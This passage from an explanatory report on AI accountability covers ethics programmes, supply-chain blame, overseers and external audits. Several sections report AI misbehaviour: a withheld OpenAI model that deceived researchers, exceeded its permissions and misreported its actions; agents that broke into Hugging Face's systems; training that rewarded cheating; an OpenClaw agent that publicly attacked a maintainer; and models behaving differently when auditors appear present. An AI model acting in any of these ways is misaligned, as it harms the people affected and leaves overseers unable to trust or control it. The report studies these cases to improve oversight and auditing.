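The studies give good evidence that programmes have grown and that the people in them feel outranked. They give very little evidence about whether programmes prevent harm, because interviews with staff cannot measure that. Few of the studies examined the companies building the most capable models, a gap that Deng and colleagues list for future research.

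### Authority and career risk

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies and observed industry workshops. Many of these workers had no authority over product teams and had to persuade them to cooperate. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to show results in companies that rewarded what could be measured. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships their influence depended on.

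Ali and colleagues argue that, as a result, individuals carried the risk of raising a problem, especially those from marginalised groups. When an employee delays a launch to prevent harm, the setback to the company is visible but the prevented harm is not, so nobody can credit her for it. Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common retaliation is, but they suggest why a reviewer might approve a release despite her doubts.

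Researchers often describe these problems as a gap between principle and practice. The phrase implies that a company first settles its principles and then fails to apply them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a study published in November, question this picture. They interviewed 14 people who design, build or oversee AI systems for combating human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field is committed to a moral purpose, so indifference is an unlikely explanation for what goes wrong. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that an ethical concern could disappear at four points:

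- Perception. An investigator who linked visa, travel and financial records had almost nothing to say when asked about racial profiling.
- Judgement. An intelligence specialist recognised the privacy problem but thought that stopping exploitation mattered more.
- Action. A developer believed that building a forced-labour tool responsibly meant spending time with the people it would affect, but had neither the money nor the mandate to do so. Another developer thought the ethics of a tool were a matter for whoever used it.
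- Materialisation, meaning whether the concern ends up in the finished system. One team built a model that gave more weight to protecting vulnerable people, but few people used it.

Some concerns survived all four. One organisation, designing a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation, assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has a quick-exit button and no user accounts, and its sessions reset after two hours of inactivity.

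The study is small, relies on people's own accounts, and includes no survivors of trafficking. Still, it gives good reason to think that the gap is several gaps with different remedies. Ethics training may help someone who has not noticed a problem. It would not help the vendor's reviewer, who noticed the duplicate wages and judged them serious but lacked the authority to hold the release. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that a clear mandate helped. A researcher whose unit existed to protect victims could refuse to share the victims' data with the police, while others might have had to fight to do so.

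### Programmes for show

Some critics go further and argue that a company can have committees, audits and trained staff and still release exactly what it would have released without them. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance. They cite Lauren Edelman's research, which showed that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and procedures that could end up having little connection to how they treated workers. Courts sometimes accepted these procedures as evidence of diligence even though practice had not changed. Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in corporate privacy work. As with the weak standard for DNA software, a tribunal might take the vendor's six-stage review as proof of care.

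Google's short-lived advisory council is an often-cited example. In March 2019 the company announced a group of outside experts who would consider difficult questions under its AI principles. The members were unpaid, would have met four times a year, and could only make recommendations, which no one at Google, including its product teams, had to follow. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after criticism of its membership, so its influence was never tested in practice.

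The evidence that this is widespread in AI is only suggestive. Deng and colleagues say only that similar dynamics may already be emerging. But much of the worry comes from practitioners, who told researchers that their reviews risked becoming box-ticking under time pressure.

### What practitioners can say in reply

Practitioners can argue that accountability imposed from outside an organisation achieves little unless someone inside can act on it. Finance, healthcare and recruitment already have laws on privacy or discrimination. In the few studies of these fields that Deng and colleagues found, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise, so the testing remained improvised. If a tribunal ordered the vendor to stop flagging people with duplicate wages, someone at the vendor would have to understand the order, find the fault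 and test the repair.

Employees can also see problems earlier than anyone else. The reviewer learned of the duplicate wages before launch, whereas a tribunal would normally learn of them only after someone had lost her rent money. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before July 2026 knew about it because they worked there.

Kroll argues in *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (2022), an essay for The Regulatory Review, that technical controls make AI safe only as part of a programme with staff, training, maintenance and people who respond to what the controls detect. Similarly, a smoke detector is useful only in a building with an evacuation plan and a fire service. Safety is also hard to write into a purchase contract, because no single test demonstrates it. An expert can prove that software has a security flaw by exploiting it, but no test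 can prove that it has none.

Kroll's example is a system that ranks women's job applications below men's because it predicts promotion from past records, and the company has promoted fewer women. An engineer could adjust the scores. But the company was promoting fewer women before it bought any AI, and a manager would have to ask why, which no outside auditor can do for the company.

These replies explain convincingly why accountability needs programmes, but they don't quite answer the critics, because a programme that exists only for show also has staff, training and a budget. Practitioners and critics probably disagree less than it seems, since many practitioners want the authority that critics say they lack.

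### Telling the two apart

The most useful evidence is about decisions that the programme changed. Suppose two vendors each review 200 releases in a year.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Reviews completed | 100% | 100% |
| Releases a reviewer challenged | 60 | 20 |
| Changed after the challenge | 45 | 0 |
| Stopped after the challenge | 3 | 0 |
| Launched unchanged under an exception | 12 | 20 |

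The programmes would look identical in an annual report that included only the first two rows. The remaining rows show that every challenge at Vendor B ended in an exception, so its reviewers had no effect.

These totals could still mislead. Vendor A might be counting trivial changes to the wording of a form, and Vendor B might have excellent engineers whose products need few changes. An outsider could check by re-reviewing a sample of Vendor B's releases to see what its reviewers missed. The company could also plant a known fault in a product and see whether the programme stopped it, as airports test their screeners with dummy weapons.

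Dated review records would show whether a reviewer objected before the decision or somebody wrote up the objection afterwards. Personnel records would show whether reviewers' bonuses depended on launches and what happened to the careers of people who objected. The register of exceptions would show how many had passed their expiry date. The best evidence would be a fall in the number of people harmed. A company could look for this by, for example, introducing reviews in some product teams before others and comparing the complaints.

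### Who can say no?

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want companies to make some of this evidence public. They ask who inside an organisation can stop an AI system, not just recommend a stop or request a delay. They also ask who answers for letting the system go ahead, who checks the decision from outside, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They wrote mainly about the companies developing the most advanced models, but intend the questions for any hospital, bank or ministry that uses AI.

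An answer has to contain four things, which the vendor could supply as follows:

- An identifiable person who owns the decision. The vendor would name the vice-president, since "the release committee" would not be enough.
- A date when the arrangement took effect or will do so. The vendor would say since when its vice-presidents have been able to overrule reviewers.
- A number that someone else can measure. It might report how many releases reviewers challenged and how many of those it changed.
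- A stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation. If neither has happened, the vendor must admit it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer such an admission to an account of the company's procedures. They care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge than about the number of stops, which they don't treat as a score because frequent stops could mean either vigilant reviewers or careless engineers. They also want protection for whoever objects, and compare this to Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord without being punished.

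Naming one person risks giving the company a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the wider record of evidence and objections, and by having any later review judge the decision rather than its outcome. A vice-president could then defend a launch that turned out badly if they had answered the reviewer's objection in writing, with reasons, but not if they had ignored it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also accept that a record provides only answerability unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty.

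They derived the proposal partly from about fifty older arrangements, ranging from football referees to bank supervision, and say that theory does not prove it will work. One advantage is that a company could publish its answers without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used a stop of this kind in September 2026. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain,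 OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its then-newest model in a competitive market, and explained why in terms specific enough for others to use. This is good evidence that its safety tests can influence its decisions. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and anyone could reasonably ask how it did on the same two evaluations.

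Of the four requirements, OpenAI best meets the one for a stop, since it blocked the model. The two evaluations partly meet the requirement for a number, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would also want to know how many other releases staff had challenged and how many of those OpenAI had changed. The relevant date is when the rule that blocked the model came into force, not when the company announced the result. Jain explained the decision, but a full answer on the owner would include whether she could have blocked the release against the chief executive's wishes.

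In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, and others thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

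In September a model failed specific tests and OpenAI decided not to release it. The November doubts were broader, came from employees speaking to a reporter, and were not tied to a comparable decision. Staff may talk to reporters for many reasons, so this does not prove that internal channels had failed. But it raises the question of what an employee can do if a model passes every required test and she still thinks it is dangerous.

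In its reply, Anthropic also identifies a weakness in relying on a release decision. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did so during testing, so refusing to release them would not have prevented the break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that companies should also record earlier ones, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. A programme controls only part of the risk if it can block a launch but has no authority over training or internal use.

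By Bovens's definition, OpenAI held the team that built GPT-6.1 to account if the team had to justify the model to people who could refuse the launch. Towards everyone else, OpenAI's decision to hold the model back was self-restraint, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and could have lowered the standard instead. That restraint may have protected many people, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But a user harmed by a later model could not rely on it, because holding back one model gives her no right to an explanation of why OpenAI released another.

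## Finding someone who can answer

A person harmed by an AI system has to know whom to ask for an explanation. Often several parties could answer, and each has a reason to point to another. Nissenbaum describes how this happens through four barriers to accountability (many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability). Cooper and colleagues examined each barrier in machine learning and concluded that the technology had strengthened all four.

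### Five links in a chain

Different people define a model's task, choose the data, train many versions, pick the best one and monitor it in use. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a bias in the data can grow when a later group picks the best version, so the fault may not lie in any one stage. Few developers carry out every stage themselves, and the models they download may contain components made by still other teams.

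Suppose the vendor in the benefits case rebuilds its product on a general-purpose language model rented from a large developer. The model reads each claimant's wage records and produces a fraud score. Five parties now contribute to each fraud flag.

| Link | Controls | Knows | Disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, which sells wage records | Which records it collects and how it cleans them | That two payroll firms sometimes file the same month | Accuracy, and fitness for any particular use |
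| Model developer | Training, updates and which versions customers can use | How it trained and tested the model | Whatever customers build with the model |
| Application builder (the vendor) | The instructions to the model and the score that triggers a flag | How the product performed on closed cases | Faults in the rented model, and decisions about claims |
| Deployer (the agency) | Whether a flag stops payments, and how long staff have to check it | Benefits law, and who has complained | The inner workings of a product it bought |
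| User (the caseworker) | Whether to confirm this flag | What is on the screen | The quota, the threshold and the model |

The supplier knows about duplicate returns and the agency knows that rent money is stopped when an income appears to double, but neither knows what the other knows. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of a chain may not know about a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may come from how components interact and so appear only in use. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

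Accountability can still be shared, with each party answering for its own part. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that the organisation using the system remain primarily responsible, while the others have duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In this case, the supplier might have to disclose duplicate returns and the vendor might have to test for them, while the agency would answer to the claimant.

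### Legal duty without the evidence

The agency that stopped the claimant's money would normally have the legal duty to explain why, but it may not be able to. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that organisations often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service but not what happened in between. They may have no record of the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that applied. The developer may also have updated the model since, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

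The agency could therefore have the claimant's two wage returns and her score of 0.91 but no way to tell which version of the model produced the score. Running her file again would not identify that version if the developer had replaced the model.

The developer may have the missing records but owes the claimant nothing under a contract she didn't sign. This is an example of ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues add that companies sometimes refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy.

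The agency could avoid part of this problem by refusing to buy the product unless the vendor records the model version behind every score and gives notice of updates. It also doesn't need the developer's help to explain why it stopped payments after one quick check, since that was its own decision.

### How engineers assign responsibility

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; published in *Big Data & Society* in 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

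Participants furthest from the eventual users saw the least connection between their work and its use. An academic who had found a better way to optimise models said people could abuse it only in the ways they could abuse any machine learning. Another upstream participant compared the work to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels.

An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing components. He did not believe anyone would check its output for bias. He expected the next engineer to know about the problem, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible.

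At a company closer to the users, which made virtual-reality software for defence clients, the technical lead was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers. Responsibility had passed down the chain to a company that knew its users, and then to another department within that company.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, which means dividing software into self-contained parts so that engineers can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity has engineering benefits, but it encourages people to treat whatever lies outside their part as someone else's concern. Growth makes this worse. One participant knew all of his team's current clients but expected to lose track of them once the product was public.

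The study can't show how common these attitudes are, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, all but one of the participants identified as men, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. The participants did have some reason for their views, since nobody who publishes an optimisation method can inspect every use of it.

But some of them had more influence than others claimed to have. One team removed parts of its face-detection software that would have made it easy to adapt to identify people. Another disliked a request to track garment workers, who were on camera from six in the morning until nine at night, and kept delaying the project until the client gave up. Neither team fully controlled what customers did, but both made a harmful use less likely.

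Widder and Nafus suggest several remedies. Engineers could add what they learn to a model's documentation as it changes hands, and customers could routinely question their suppliers, as buyers of physical goods often do. A more radical option is to build each system with the people it will affect, which would be slower and harder to scale. Customer questions are probably the easiest place to start, because a large buyer such as a benefits agency can switch suppliers.

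### Errors as bad luck

Even when someone traces an error to a particular team, the team may reply that such errors are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues note that what counts as unavoidable changes over time. As debugging tools improved, people came to see some software faults as negligence rather than bad luck, but machine learning has made other errors easier to excuse. In one experiment they cite, a tumour-detection model's performance varied surprisingly widely when researchers changed only the order of the training examples.

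The developer of an AI system decides how many versions to train, how to compare them and which to release. A court or regulator can ask about those decisions even if the developer attributes a missed tumour to chance.

A developer can also call a wrong result a bug and, if nobody accepts that, point out that the model is still within its promised error rate. The second defence treats the error rate as a natural property of the model, when someone decided that it was good enough.

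Cooper and colleagues draw some encouragement from research on discrimination. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for biased results and correct them, which made it harder to excuse such results as inherent in statistics.

### The nearest human

Companies may also blame the person using the system. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla Autopilot crashes, where blaming drivers for misuse can draw attention away from unclear or misleading design.

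Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had to infer the water level from an indirect reading that was wrong. The pipe that set off the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

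Elish's opening example, which is more recent, shows that an overseer can be at fault and still carry more than a fair share of the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, and had also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers.

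Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, examine what it would take for an overseer to deserve that blame. They argue that people can oversee an AI agent effectively only if they:

- know what it can do and how it tends to fail
- can see and interpret what it is doing
- can limit what it does
- can step in before a mistake becomes serious

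Passi and Singh found that builders mostly supply approval prompts and pause buttons, which help with the last of these and sometimes the third. A pause button is of little use unless the person using it can tell when to press it.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how hard that can be. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and someone who checked only the answer would have approved it.

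Checking the work takes much longer. Passi and Singh describe another test, in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour just to read them.

The caseworker in the benefits case has eight minutes for each flag and no authority over the threshold or the quota. If the agency disciplines her for missing the duplicate return and changes nothing else, the next claimant will be no safer. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give overseers time, training and explicit authority, including the power to halt an agent. They also want organisations to make access to the relevant logs a condition of adopting a system, so that access doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

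### The "rogue" machine

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, companies and investigators often described them as "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that this language attributes a company's decisions to its software. They argue that investigators should first ask who set the agents' goals and limits, and who let the tests continue. If investigators start with why the model behaved as it did, the company can present the harm as new and unforeseeable, which helps it in court. Yet OpenAI itself reported that it had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work.

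The word "autonomous" is particularly confusing because it has two meanings. Medsker and Virmani (2026) explain in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at every step. For philosophers in the tradition of Kant, it means the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles, which is the basis of moral responsibility. People who take the engineering term in this moral sense may think the agent itself should answer for what it did. If an agent deletes a company's database, saying that it "acted autonomously" may sound like an explanation, but it doesn't identify who gave the agent permission to delete databases.

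The objection is largely right but goes too far in places. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the July agents were uncontrollable. That may be true of those agents, but Axios reported later in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had found some of their stronger internal models hard to contain. Investigators also need to study how models behave. OpenAI found partly through such study that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that finding counts against the company.

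"Misaligned" is also less evasive than "rogue". Researchers use it for a model whose behaviour or goals differ from what its developers intended, so the term describes a defect in something the developers made. A company that cannot control a model still has to explain why it decided to run it.

### A claim that accountability can be impossible

Cooper and colleagues think that people can weaken all four barriers. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". (The lead author, Long Hoang Nguyen, is not the Stephanie Nguyen who wrote about rogue agents.)

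Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues compare being accountable to being a company director. An institution has to confer the position of director on someone able to fill it, so expertise alone is not enough. In the same way, accountability needs someone who can justify conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. If an arrangement offers no such candidate, nobody can be held to account however hard people try. They call this constitutive unaccountability.

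They developed the idea from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews. A database search for work on AI or algorithms that used words such as "unaccountable" returned 472 results, which they screened and then supplemented by following citations. The interviews, which they had conducted for a broader project, were with 13 technical, seven legal and seven sociotechnical specialists. From these sources they drew 20 conditions in nine categories:

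- Actor network dynamics: too many people, firms or agents share the work, or one firm is too powerful to challenge.
- Sanction incapacity: nobody can sue, fine or imprison the actor being blamed.
- Regulatory gap: the rules are unclear, or the people building systems don't know them.
- Systemic ambiguity: nobody can explain an output or trace its cause.
- Moral incapacity: the actor cannot understand blame or learn from it.
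- Temporal rationalization: the system moves too fast for its overseers, or knowledge about it decays.
- Accountability displacement: people shift blame to the machine, to users or to someone without authority.
- Ideological rationalization: people describe AI as inevitable or beyond human control.
- Economic-driven prioritization: speed and profit come first.

The conditions can reinforce one another. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand and therefore harder to oversee. Two conditions appeared in the interviews but in none of the 15 papers. One was that nobody can sanction the actor in question, which interviewees asserted without giving a legal or philosophical reason. The other, described in 20 interview passages, was practitioners' lack of contact with the standards for their work, which writing another standard would not fix.

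The sample is biased, because a search for "unaccountable" will mostly find papers that describe a problem. One researcher coded all the interviews, although the whole group discussed the results. The list is therefore more useful as a set of things to check than as a measure of how often accountability fails.

### OpenClaw

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues turned the 20 conditions into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, open-source software that people use to run AI agents on their own computers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X, all under an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about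 a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the system's judgement, claims that it was too complex to govern, and pressure for profit. Hundreds of people had contributed to OpenClaw, which had no designated owner, and its licence disclaimed all liability. The default template for an agent's personality included the line "You're becoming someone". The agent apologised for the attack but immediately continued submitting code to other projects.

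Seventeen out of 20 is less serious than it sounds, because some of the questions ask whether the AI system is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can learn from consequences. A spreadsheet would fail all three, yet people still hold its users to account. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues also acknowledge that they applied the questions to a single, unusually autonomous system and relied on three public sources. The benefits agency would probably do much better, since it has an address, a legal duty to the claimant and a director who chose the quota.

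### Changing the arrangement

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues use "regardless of effort" to mean effort within an existing arrangement, and they accept that people can often change the arrangement, so their main claim is also less drastic than the phrase suggests. A company can solve some of the problems by allocating responsibility clearly, while others need new laws or incentives. They consider accountability impossible under any arrangement only where the candidate for accountability lacks the necessary capacities altogether, as an AI system does. But people harmed by an agent don't need the agent itself to answer, and one of the interviewees made this point by remarking that a person bitten by a dog sues the owner.

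So the test is whether realistic changes would produce an owner in a case like OpenClaw. One change would be to assign liability in advance. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent a harm, who would have to pay for it without proof that they were at fault. If the law made whoever runs an agent liable for what it does to others, the maintainer would not have to work out which of several hundred contributors was to blame. The software licence would probably not protect the operator, because the maintainer never agreed to it. The maintainer might get compensation but no explanation, and he would still have to find the operator.

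Naming an owner works well inside an organisation, where one person can have both the responsibility and the authority. Naming the head of the OpenClaw software project would help less, because that person cannot switch off copies on other people's computers and would be another moral crumple zone. The right person is the operator, who chose to run this agent and could stop it.

Accountability in the matplotlib case therefore depends mostly on identifying operators. A platform such as GitHub could require every agent's account to belong to a verified person, and disclose that person's name after a serious complaint. Number plates work in a similar way, making most drivers traceable without preventing every hit-and-run. Some operators would use false names, live beyond the reach of the courts or have no money. Platforms could at least block agents whose operators they could not verify.

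With all three changes in place, the agent would still act quickly and its reasoning would still be obscure. The operator might not know why it wrote the attack. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires people to justify their own conduct, and the operator could explain why they let an agent pass as human and publish its writing unchecked. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues expect those who benefit from current arrangements to resist such changes, so progress may be slow, but the technology does not prevent it.

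## Outside auditors and what they can see

A claimant who has found the organisation that must answer to her still depends on what it chooses to say about its system. An external audit, in which an independent party assesses a system or organisation against stated expectations, gives her a way to check what it says. Diakopoulos cautions in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that an audit only produces information, which a court, regulator or citizens' group then has to understand and use. How useful that information is depends largely on the terms of the audit.

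### The terms of an audit

Suppose welfare advisers persuade the benefits agency to commission an outside audit of its fraud model. Somebody has to settle six matters:

- Selection and payment. If the vendor picks and pays the auditor, she has a reason to be gentle in the hope of next year's contract. A public audit office has less of one.
- The standard. The auditor needs something specific to test, such as whether the model flags honest people in two groups at similar rates.
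- Access. The auditor may see only the model's scores, or also its inner workings, or also the vendor's and agency's records.
- Method. She might draw her own sample of claims or accept the closed cases that the vendor offers.
- Publication. She may be free to publish, or the agency may be able to delay, edit or suppress her report.
- Response. Someone may have to reply to the findings by a certain date, or nobody may have to do anything.

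A contract term that bans publication can spoil an otherwise good audit. If the vendor hires a respected firm and gives it everything it asks for but forbids it to publish, the vendor can still truthfully advertise that independent experts have audited the model. The advisers would never learn that the experts found the model three times as likely to flag honest people with irregular work.

### Outputs, internals and records

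An auditor with black-box access can submit cases to a model and see its outputs, but not how it produced them. This is enough to prove some faults. The auditor could write a hundred invented claims, copy each one with a second wage return added for the same month, and compare the scores. If the scores jump, she has found what went wrong in the claimant's case without seeing any code. But she has to trust that the vendor connected her to the model the agency uses.

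An auditor of language models also has to worry that the model may behave differently for auditors. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Krywko describes tests by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

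Access to internals, or white-box access, adds the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer. An auditor can use these to look for signs that a model is lying. She can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether its safeguards survive, which Diakopoulos gives as an example of how the parameters are useful. She would not learn from any of this why the agency gave caseworkers eight minutes per file.

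For that she needs company records, such as training data, test reports, incident logs and registers of exceptions. She could learn only from records that the vendor's vice-president knew about the duplicate wages and approved the release anyway. But too many records can overwhelm an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more useful than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

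METR and Redwood Research had an unusual mix of access when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They could read the agents' transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance.

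### How much access is enough?

Auditors tend to ask for as much access as they can get, while companies resist because it may expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how useful that access is to auditors. They simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how many layers of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

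In the first task, a probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and allowed the probe between 4 and 100 queries. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the difficulty is collecting enough of them.

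The fraud model wrongly flags about 1.0 per cent of honest claimants with steady jobs and 3.2 per cent of those with irregular work. An auditor could detect this difference without access to the vendor's code, but she would need enough cases. If she checked 100 honest files from each group, she would expect one wrong flag in the first and three in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 files from each, she would expect about 20 and 64, and could estimate the difference at roughly 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

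The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The probe took a query and a response, and classified the response as real or as the model's response to a different input, substituted by the developer. Goyal and colleagues scored this by AUC, the same measure as in the sepsis studies, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes with access only to the model's yes-or-no decision scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. An auditor who suspects the company of tampering therefore can't make up for poor access by running more tests.

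For the third task, the probes had to detect lies told by four openly available language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The average AUCs were roughly as follows.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so most of the benefit came from fairly modest access. But all these figures are for the kind of lie the researchers had trained the probe on, in which models were instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 on such lies and only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something. More data sometimes made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had learned quirks of the familiar ones.

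A real auditor would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The researchers ran each combination 64 times and plotted the best result, and they already knew which responses were lies. The models in the first two tasks were also tiny. The study did not vary access to logs or internal documents, though Goyal and colleagues suggest this as an extension. The results imply that a law requiring "access" should specify its purpose and how many queries and how much computing power the auditor gets. A company that refuses to open its model could reasonably offer more queries instead to a fairness auditor, but not to an auditor checking whether it had doctored the responses.

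### Gender Shades and its follow-up

One of the best-known AI audits was done without being commissioned and used only the systems' outputs. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the researchers named the companies when they published the results.

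Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the original audit had not named.

| Company | In the original audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
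| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved, most of all on darker-skinned women. None of them now had an overall error rate above 4.5 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for Amazon and 6.6 per cent for Kairos. IBM's software was still wrong about one darker-skinned woman in six. Publicity probably prompted the improvement, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't confirm this, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may also have improved, from a worse start. The named companies also knew which kind of test to prepare for.

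The auditors in this case chose their own standard, needed no one's permission and could publish what they liked. They had no power over the companies, but the companies faced questions from the press and from customers who could buy a rival product. The claimant, by contrast, cannot take her claim to another benefits agency.

In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane, Ryan Steed and colleagues reviewed audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups, academics and consultancies, and found that only a subset had led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Those audits differed from the rest in their design, their methods and the institutions around them, so a technically good audit could still achieve nothing if nobody was in a position to act on it. They also point out that some of AI's effects on society are unsuited to auditing.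 Diakopoulos explains that some expectations are hard to measure and that some harms appear only over a long period.

### Evaluators inside the companies

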